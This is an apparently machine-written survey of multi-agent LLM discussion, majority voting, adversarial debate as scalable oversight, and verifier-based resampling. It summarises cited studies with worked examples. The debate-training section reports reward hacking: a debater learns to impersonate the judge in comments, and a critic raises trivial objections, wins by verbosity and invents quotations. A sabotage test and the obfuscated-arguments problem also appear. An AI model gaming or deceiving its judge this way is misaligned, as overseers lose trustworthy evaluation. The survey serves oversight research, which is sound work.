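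This works like Pólya's urn, a standard example in probability theory. Put two white balls in an urn for the right answer and one black ball for a wrong one, so the chance of drawing white is 2/3. Draw a ball, then return it with another of the same colour:

- With probability 2/3 the ball is white, and the chance of white rises to 3/4.
- With probability 1/3 the ball is black, and the chance of white falls to 2/4.

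The expected chance of white is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4 = 2/3, the same as before. Any one urn may drift towards white or black, but the average over many urns stays at 2/3 however long the drawing continues. A process whose expected next value equals its current value is called a *martingale*.

For the general case, let p be an instance's belief in the right answer and A the total of its counts. It reads n answers from instances whose average belief in the right answer is q. Its expected new belief is

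(A × p + n × q) / (A + n)

This is a weighted average of p and q, so if q equals p the result is p.

The theorem covers only each instance's belief, but the same example shows why discussion can make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose five instances all start with counts of 2 and 1. If they vote immediately, the majority is right 79.0% of the time. If they first read all five answers, update their counts and answer again, the majority is right only 75.7% of the time. The average instance is no more accurate than before, and the instances now tend to be wrong at the same time because they have all read the same five answers.

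The result assumes that instances count answers without weighing them, so a careful derivation has the same effect as a guess. It also assumes that each instance's belief equals the average belief of those it reads. The second assumption holds when identical instances all read one another, but it can fail when some see more answers than others. In a line of three instances, for example, the middle one reads both neighbours while each end reads only the middle, and their beliefs soon differ.

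Choi and colleagues describe the measured accuracy of individual instances as essentially flat from round to round. This is true only on some benchmarks. Qwen's accuracy stayed at 80% on medical questions for five rounds but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The figures also seem to start after the first round of reading, so the biggest change may come before the first reported round. On arithmetic, Qwen averaged 81.4% in single runs but 54.0% in that round, a drop the martingale model doesn't explain.

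Responses were limited to 512 tokens, so some of the fall in scores may come from answers being cut off rather than from instances persuading each other of wrong answers. In single runs on GSM8K, Qwen2.5 32B scored 75.7%, below the 87.1% of the much smaller 7B model, which also suggests that something other than reasoning affected the scores.

One remedy, based on the model, is to make right answers more influential than wrong ones. In an experiment that used the answer key, Choi and colleagues locked in an instance's answer as soon as it was right. Qwen then averaged 82.9% after five rounds, compared with about 71% for ordinary discussion. Users don't have the answer key, so the researchers also substituted the majority's answer for it. In one version, instances kept any answer that matched the majority, and in another they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both versions did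 better than ordinary discussion, but neither averaged more than 76.3%, which is below the 76.9% from a plain vote.

### Weighing answers

Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion by dropping the first assumption. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set out their theory beside that of Choi and colleagues. It assumes that a hidden concept, such as the correct interpretation of the problem, determines how likely each response is. An instance that reads several responses multiplies these likelihoods to work out which concept is probably true:

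P(concept | responses) ∝ P(concept) × P(response 1 | concept) × P(response 2 | concept) × …

Suppose three instances are looking for the cause of a software fault, and two explanations seem equally likely at first. Two instances give vague arguments for the wrong explanation, each argument twice as likely to be made if that explanation is true than if the other is. The third instance traces the fault through the program and gives a response ten times as likely if the right explanation is true. The odds in favour of the right explanation are then 10 / (2 × 2), or 2.5 to 1, although a vote would have chosen the wrong one by two to one.

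Hu and colleagues call a response like the third a correct seed. They prove that a seed raises expected accuracy in the next round and that, under further conditions, the discussion is more accurate than the opening vote. The proof assumes that instances weigh responses correctly. If an instance finds a detailed but wrong argument ten times as convincing as the others, the same formula implies that the error will spread. Instances of the same model probably find similar arguments convincing, so a second instance may not catch the mistake.

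Yoa and colleagues conclude that groups should discuss only when a correction is likely. In their system, one instance first answers alone. If the token probabilities in its answer suggest that it is unsure, another instance challenges it, and further instances may then help. They report accuracy comparable to a full discussion while using about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single run. *iMAD* (2025) proposes a similar filter, because most discussion systems use three to five times as many tokens as one instance and sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Neither filter can catch an error when the first instance is confident in its answer.

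Instances can also state how confident they are. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the counting model so that more confident answers add more to the counts. If a white draw from the urn adds two white balls and a black draw adds one black ball, the expected chance of white rises from 66.7% to 2/3 × 4/5 + 1/3 × 2/4 = 70%. If wrong answers carry the greater weight instead, so that a black draw adds two black balls and a white draw adds one white ball, the chance falls to 63.3%.

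Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer rises on average during discussion if more confident answers are more likely to be right. This condition is hard to meet because it must hold among answers to the same question. A model may be more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, yet still be most confident in the popular wrong answer when a question is misleading.

Language models tend to overstate their confidence, so Zhu and colleagues trained their models to give accurate scores from 0 to 10 and to use the scores of others. They also tried a second change, in which the group starts from more varied answers. They drew ten answers and kept five that included as many different ones as possible. Averaging their results over six benchmarks gives:

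| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Vote among five | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary discussion, five rounds | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Discussion with varied starting answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Discussion with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Both changes | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Varied starting answers and training without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of confidence, which added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama. The gains also appeared on two benchmarks not used in training. The comparison with a vote is less fair because the vote used five answers from an untrained model, while the discussions used at least 25 responses.

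### A right answer to find

Starting with varied answers makes it more likely that at least one is right. The share of discussions that began with a right answer rose from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama. However, the method discards how many instances gave each answer. If six of ten answers are right and the other four are all different, the group starts with one right answer and four wrong ones. A vote among the ten would have picked the right answer, but the smaller group has to recognise it by judging the answers themselves.

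Zhu and colleagues report a statistically significant correlation between the variety of the opening answers and the gain from discussion, but it was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, so variety explains less than 1% of the variation in gain.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, use a simple accounting identity to separate finding a right answer from recognising it. They call the share of questions on which a vote fails although at least one member was right *recoverable headroom*. The gain from discussion over a vote is then

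headroom × share recovered
+ questions with no right answer at the start × share newly solved
− questions the vote got right × share spoiled

When a vote is already right most of the time, a discussion that spoils even a small share of the right answers can cancel the gain from correcting a good share of the wrong ones. Suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions, at least one member is right on another 12% that the vote gets wrong, and nobody is right on the remaining 18%. A discussion that corrects 40% of the 12% gains 4.8 points, and solving 5% of the 18% adds 0.9. If it also spoils 5% of the vote's right answers, it loses 3.5 points, for a net gain of 2.2. Spoiling 10% would turn this into a net loss of 1.3 points.

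Zhao and colleagues compared discussions among four instances with votes over 20 answers, which they treat as an equal budget. With Qwen3 4B, discussion averaged 74.8% and the vote 71.6%. With OLMo 3 7B, discussion averaged 60.1% and the vote 58.2%. Most of Qwen3's gain came from one set of 60 questions about morality, where discussion scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the averages were 78.3% and 77.5%. OLMo's results also varied, with discussion scoring ten points more on accounting but three points less on a set of competition mathematics problems. With the older and smaller Qwen2.5 3B, discussion brought little or no gain over a vote.

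In one study, researchers made slightly different versions of each model by adding small random changes to its weights, then chose four that tended to be right on different questions. In repeated tests, discussion among these versions raised average accuracy by 1.5 to 2.0 points over ordinary discussion when the researchers used an answer key to choose them, and by 1.0 to 1.1 points when they used agreement between versions instead.

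Picking more carefully from the opening answers explains only part of the gains. A single judging step right after the opening answers raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5%. With the same step, accuracy reached 78.3% after two rounds of discussion and 78.5% after three.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether instances respond to reasons as well as numbers by showing them either a right or a wrong argument, matched in length and with the stated answer removed. The right argument left instances more favourable to the right answer than the wrong one did. This is encouraging, but an instance that believed every argument would show the same difference. It would be better evidence if right arguments persuaded instances more than wrong ones did.

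### Conformity and lost alternatives

Discussion can also remove right answers. The table shows results from one of Zhao and colleagues' groups, made of four versions of Qwen3 4B, on 300 questions:

| | Before discussion | After round 3 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vote is right | 72.3% | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| At least one member is right | 84.0% | 77.7% | 76.3% |

The vote's accuracy rose by four points, but on at least 7.7% of the questions, an instance had the right answer at the start and none had it by the end. After round 5, the share of questions that at least one instance got right was the same as the share the vote got right, so choosing among the final answers could not have improved on the vote. If a test suite or a person can check the answers afterwards, the opening answers may be more useful than the final consensus.

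Conformity may be one reason discussion among instances fails to correct errors. *BenchForm*, a benchmark from *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), measures how far language models, including GPT-4o, go along with a group. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which pressure from the majority kept instances from correcting errors on their own. The 2026 paper itself studies whether computer programs are correct, and it argues that a single round of discussion can erase the disagreement that a checker needs.

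Agreement among instances is weaker evidence for an answer when they have discussed it than when they reached it independently. After a discussion, four of five instances may have copied the fifth, in which case their answers amount to only one draw from the model's distribution.

Telling a group to seek consensus can make this worse. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, find that groups given this instruction filter out informative disagreement. They instead asked members to help one another with truthful and informative messages, which worked better than earlier designs at tasks such as finding errors. Their tests used pairs of different models, so the benefit may not carry over to copies of one model.

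Another approach is to sometimes choose the minority's answer. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* reports that He and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when to overrule the majority after a discussion, and that 81.2% of its reversals were correct.

### Experts and compromise

If one member knows more than the others, the group should defer to it. Pappu and colleagues found that teams tended to compromise instead. The teams in their ranking exercises consisted of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or a mixture of the two. As in the yacht-fire task, naming the expert helped little in most cases, even when every member was prompted to start from the expert's ranking and avoid averaging.

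In a test of whether discussion itself caused the loss, all four members had the expert's information. These teams did about as well as a single expert on all three exercises. In an exercise about surviving on the Moon, the average ranking error was 15.0 for one expert alone, 16.2 for a team of four experts, and 25.4 for a team of one expert and three members who lacked the information. The loss therefore came from combining members with unequal information.

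Pappu and colleagues used another model to classify what team members said to one another. Teams did worse when non-experts proposed a middle position and better when those members deferred to the expert. The correlations were clear in two exercises but not significant in the yacht-fire task. The gap between team and expert performance also grew as teams went from two members to four and then eight.

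Compromise may help protect a team from sabotage. In a separate test, one member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the team, and the result hardly changed. Pappu and colleagues suggest that averaging dilutes the influence of both experts and saboteurs. They also suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they did not compare their models with versions that lacked this training.

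On five question-answering benchmarks, the paper's teams mixed four different models. They fell short of a team that always picks a member with the right answer by between 6.3% (MMLU-Pro) and 41.1% (Humanity's Last Exam). The paper's abstract gives this range for teams that knew who the expert was, but the range was calculated from teams that did not know. Teams that received a hint about which member was best informed on each question fell about 4% to 24% short, and they beat their best single member on four of the five benchmarks. A real user would rarely have such a hint.

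The same experiments provide a test of Du and colleagues' protocol on stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each benchmark had 100 questions, and these teams received no hints:

| | Vote | Discussion | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83% | 87% | 86.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 80% | 78% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 48% | 52% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 26% | 29% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 70% | 73.5% |

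Discussion beat the vote on every benchmark, by 4 to 12 points, probably because the members were unequal in ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 29% alone and the other three models scored between 12.5% and 15%, so those three could easily outvote it. In a discussion, they could read its reasoning and change their answers. But discussion beat the best member on only two benchmarks, by at most two points, and it used far more computation.

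Copies of one model have no stronger member to learn from unless they hold different evidence. Most comparisons of voting and discussion among copies have used models with 3 to 32 billion weights, or GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Stronger models may be better at recognising a good argument, which would help discussion. But the right answer may also be in the minority on fewer questions, which would leave fewer mistakes for discussion to correct.

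## Adversarial debate before a judge

In an *adversarial debate*, two instances argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Copies of one model with the same evidence have little to tell one another in a discussion, but a debate between them can still be useful because it is meant to inform the judge.

The judge may be a person or a weaker model. Researchers mostly study debate as a form of *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Developers could also use the judge's verdicts as rewards in training, and a model trained on wrong verdicts would learn to produce convincing errors.

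### The game and its theory

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a debate game in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and a single model can learn it by playing both sides.

Suppose a judge is deciding where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of argument, but if both debaters always choose their best argument, it is evidence about all the others.

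The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar often has to invent further lies to protect the first, while the opponent needs to expose only one. For example, two debaters can see a photograph that the judge can't. Alice truthfully says that a small green patch is a cat's eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, says the patch is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would continue above and below the patch, and Bob then has to explain why it doesn't. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as one to test in each setting.

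They also compare debate with classes of problems in complexity theory. In this comparison, the judge is a program limited to polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size.

- Alone, the program can solve the problems in the class P.
- With one adviser who supplies evidence to check, such as a completed sudoku, it can solve those in NP.
- With two debaters who play perfectly, and a number of turns that may grow polynomially, it can solve those in PSPACE, which are all the problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory. Most experts believe this class is much larger than NP.

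Counting primes shows how a weak judge can check a huge calculation. Alice says how many primes there are below a billion, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice must then give a figure for each half of the range. Bob picks the half with the false figure, Alice splits it again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that each pair of figures adds up to the figure it split, and whether that last number is prime.

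Bob can do this only if he knows which half is wrong, which the theorem assumes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes this assumption with games in which the honest side has the higher expected payoff even when its computation is limited. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) warns against concluding from the PSPACE result that people could supervise models on all such problems, and argues that the theory should focus on learning.

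Irving and colleagues' only experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When two debaters who saw the whole image each argued for a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Both debaters had the same information, and the gain came from which pixels they chose to show the judge.

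### Hidden text and one adviser

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early test of debate with language models. The questions were about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens, and each had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo with access to the story argued for opposing answers over three rounds. The judge could not read the story, but a tool confirmed whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. Apart from this lack of access, the model judges were about as capable as the debaters.

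Khan and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive advisers made it less so.

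The single adviser was a weak baseline. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, researcher Julian Michael points out that the model judge believed the adviser about 90% of the time. A judge that always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time. Michael also reports that the advantage of stronger debaters persisted in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a later experiment with a better-calibrated judge.

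The quotations may also have mattered more than the arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that Khan and colleagues' judges did better with the quotations alone than with both. Extra rounds of debate didn't help, so the debaters may have gained little from attacking each other's claims.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore tested debate on nine tasks, six of which gave the judge the same information as the debaters. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters. Debate beat a single adviser who had to argue for an assigned answer, but the more demanding comparison is with a judge who gets no help. On the five text tasks with no hidden information, the result depended on the judge:

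| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

When the same model served as judge and debaters, there was no difference in ability for debate to make up for, and the judge had to assess a well-argued case for a wrong answer. The study used models without training them to debate or judge.

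### Training copies against each other

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train the debaters. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to get high scores from a flawed judge without doing the task well. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters. As Alice, it solved competition-style mathematics problems, and as Bob, it criticised Alice's solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged eight times whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in Alice's favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

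Without Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while her rewards kept rising. For example, she learned to write comments that impersonated the judge. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Her accuracy reached 77.3% when she was trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and her peak without Bob. Debate took more training steps to reach its peak, but more steps without Bob would not have helped, because accuracy was already falling.

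Bob also learned bad habits from the rewards. The usual prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded and raised trivial objections to the wording of the problem. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers made the judge weaker, he invented quotations. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which Alice's accuracy rose but Bob learned to mislead the judge with false criticisms.

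### A critic who may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a less adversarial design. One instance proposed an answer and argued for it. A second instance of the same model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The tasks were programming problems and grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

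The table shows how much the judge's score rose from its score when it heard only the proposer. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approves every answer scores badly.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
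| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (within noise) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (within noise) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking once it had a critic. The share of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts that it had checked fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. Because there were only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis.

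On the code tasks, replacing the critic with a second adviser did not produce as large a gain, so the gain from debate did not come just from running another instance. Nearly all of it came from the critic's first message rather than later rebuttals, although the rebuttals might still be useful in training.

### Human judges in 2026

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people as well as models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known developments in science and technology. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but did not change significantly with a single adviser (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve, so the gap of about nine points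 between the groups' final scores is a more cautious estimate of debate's advantage.

Most model judges did not improve significantly. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Judges' accuracy may also depend on which evidence they focus on. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical or concrete evidence, though the sample was small.

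### Errors that both debaters share

Unlike cooperating instances, copies trained to win a debate have a reason to attack each other's claims. They are also evenly matched. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same weights for both sides, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that the other can't refute.

A debater cannot point out an error it does not recognise. Irving and colleagues' rules allow both debaters to give the same answer, so if the model holds a false belief, both copies may defend it and the judge will hear no objection. The judge also could not rely on the debaters' confidence to reveal the error, because *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) finds that models overestimate their chances of winning even against a copy of themselves, when the true chance is 50%.

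*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives an example of such an error. Four models from different families answered 198 hard science questions, and all four were wrong on six. The paper counts four of the six as genuine shared errors. In one physics problem, every model treated a period of acceleration the same way and calculated 2,500 revolutions, while the official answer is 3,536. Two copies of one model could easily share an error like this. But the models answered independently, so the example doesn't show whether one would have found the mistake if told to attack the answer.

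Supporters of debate can reply that a debater only needs to find an error when it has a reason to look for one, even if it would make the same error when answering alone. Khan and colleagues similarly assume that criticising an answer is easier than producing one.

Elasky and colleagues' results partly support this reply. Their models solved 60–74% of the tasks alone but correctly judged 76–91% of proposed answers. A critic that approved everything would be right only as often as the proposer, so the critics must have caught many of their own model's mistakes. For example, if a model solves 65% of problems and correctly judges 85% of its solutions, then 35 of every 100 solutions are wrong. The critic misjudges only 15 of the 100, so it must catch at least 20 of the 35 wrong ones.

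Most of the remaining errors were wrong answers that the critic endorsed, especially on the puzzles, where participants tended to adopt the proposer's view of the problem. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. A judge who follows the critic this closely will also accept most of the errors the critic misses.

A debater assigned to the opposing side is under more pressure to find flaws. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues studied debates in which one copy of Gemini Pro 1.5 defended the answer the model preferred and another had to defend the alternative. The preferred answer was wrong on 12–29% of questions, depending on the type of task. In those cases, the judge was much more likely to reject it after a debate than after hearing a single adviser defend it, so the second copy could argue usefully against its own model's belief.

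However, this test and the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues had only two possible answers, one of which was always right. The researchers knew which one it was and made sure that one debater defended it. When nobody knows the right answer, both debaters may overlook it. The experiments with a proposer and a critic are closer to that situation, because the model has to produce the answer itself.

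Debates sometimes fail because of the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other's argument. In a later study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the true answers to train Bob in two ways. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but made only slow progress at convincing the judge.

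A harder case is a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can find, even if one knows the conclusion is false. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on a newer form of debate that its authors believe avoids the problem. This form works only if small changes in the probabilities used in a calculation do not greatly change the result.

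Whether a different model makes a better critic than a copy may depend on how strong the original model is. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a related experiment on when models should decline to answer. Weaker models gained more from another model's feedback than from a copy of themselves in a different role, but the strongest model gained more from the copy. A different model may have different blind spots, but it also has to be good enough to find the flaw.

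### A judge related to the debaters

The judge can share the debaters' errors too. Goel et al. measured how similar models' mistakes are with a score they call CAPA:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose each model picks an option at random according to the probabilities it gives them. Then c_obs is the chance that two models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. The other term, c_exp, is the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. If they give the right answer average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and each question has m options, then

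c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

For two models that average 0.7 accuracy on four-option questions, the expected agreement c_exp is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, κ is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement. Unlike the error correlation, CAPA distinguishes between models giving the same wrong answer to a question and giving different wrong answers.

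Goel et al. had nine models judge, without an answer key, the answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 questions. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects real accuracy, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

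Goel et al. then compared 130 models, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. This check does not rule out faulty answer keys, however. If the trend continues, choosing a judge from another developer will offer less protection as models improve.

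Goel et al. did not test debate. When two copies of a model debate, they write alike, so the judge can't favour one for its style, but it can still favour an answer it would have given itself. If that answer is wrong, the honest debater has to overcome the judge's error as well as the opponent's arguments.

Two comparisons are weak evidence that a judge gains more from debate when it is unrelated to the debaters. In the 2024 experiments with Gemini debaters, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were about equally good judges. Both benefited from debate when the text was hidden from them, but only GPT-3.5 clearly benefited on the text tasks with no hidden information. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with Claude debaters, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally accurate before the debates, and only GPT-5.2 improved. Either difference could be due to chance or to something else about the models.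 A judge related to the debaters can still benefit. All five of Elasky and colleagues' judges came from the same developer as the debaters, and the largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.5 judging its successor, Opus 4.6.

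## Many attempts and a check on the result

In a debate, a judge has to decide which argument to believe, but for some tasks a program can check the answer directly, for example by running code against tests. A *verifier* is anything that can score or check a candidate answer. With a good verifier, a group needs only one of its attempts to be correct.

### Coverage

*Coverage* is the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. If each attempt at a question is right with probability p, independently of the others, all N attempts are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so

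coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and spreads the other 50% over many different wrong answers. A vote among 20 instances is right about 2% of the time, and a larger vote does worse because the common wrong answer wins more often. But 20 attempts include a correct one 88% of the time, so a verifier that always picked out the correct answer would raise accuracy from 10% to 88%.

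The formula applies to one question at a time. Putting a model's average accuracy into it overstates coverage on a whole test, because extra attempts add little on questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts would give 96% coverage if all the problems were equally hard. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

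Coverage also means little where guessing works, as it did for the 15 models on the Colombian law questions.

### How coverage grows

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The benchmark's tests both checked the attempts and defined success, so a developer would need equally good tests to get the same result.

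On mathematics problems, which came with no such tests, Llama 3 8B's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the right answers by voting and with a trained scoring model, but the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Coverage grows slowly after many attempts because the remaining problems are the hardest. Bay and Yearick show that under a common model of how difficulty varies, the share of problems still unsolved after N attempts shrinks roughly as N^(−α), where α is small if there are many problems the model can barely solve. Halving that share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, or four times as many if α is 0.5.

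A newer curve comes from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran GPT-5 32 times on 290 very hard mathematics problems:

| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

Each doubling added less than the one before. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten of the unsolved problems. It solved none of them, but it would probably also have failed to solve a problem that it gets right once in 1,000 attempts. Using a newer model helped more than repeating attempts. GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 50% in a single run on the same set, calculated from the scores in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

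Predicting coverage for more attempts than were made is risky. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that results from n attempts per problem do not determine coverage for more than n attempts, even with unlimited problems. According to *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), training a model to reason often raises its accuracy on one attempt but lowers its coverage over many.

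### When the check makes mistakes

Now suppose the verifier passes every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts at the question above, the 100 correct answers pass, and so do 45 of the 900 wrong ones. A randomly chosen passing answer is right 100/145, or 69%, of the time. More attempts make it more likely that an answer passes, but they don't change this percentage.

Iyengar gives a formula for the chance of ending up with a right answer after N attempts:

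(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the probability that an attempt is correct and passes (0.1 in the example), and s is the probability that an attempt passes, whether or not it is correct (0.145).

| Attempts | Coverage | Right answer chosen with the imperfect check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 69% |

The limit depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. With the same verifier, the limit is 95% if the model is right half the time and 17% if it is right once in 100 attempts. If the verifier also rejected half of the correct answers, the limit in the example would fall from 69% to 53%.

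If the verifier's mistakes are random, running it again will catch most of them. Rerunning a fixed set of tests doesn't help, because a faulty program that passes once will pass every time.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested models on short programming tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the benchmarks' original tests as the verifier, and much larger test suites to check whether the programs that passed were correct. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. For some models, a passing program was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so these models could not match GPT-4o however many attempts they made.

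Passing programs are also more likely to be wrong when they come after many failures. Easy tasks tend to pass early, which leaves the hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on results for Llama 3.1 8B. It writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests pass all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. From these figures:

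- 16% of programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong.
- 42% of programs that pass on the second attempt, after one failure, are wrong.
- The figure approaches 63% as only hard tasks remain.

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, a third attempt is not worth making even if it costs nothing. In the data, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in this part of the study.

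Rao, Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026). Human experts re-marked solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. They marked as wrong 28% of the solutions that had taken two attempts, 35% of those that had taken three or four, and 49% of those that had taken five to eight.

### Proof checkers, tests, scorers and judges

A proof checker comes closest to a perfect verifier. If it accepts a proof, the proof is valid, although someone still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

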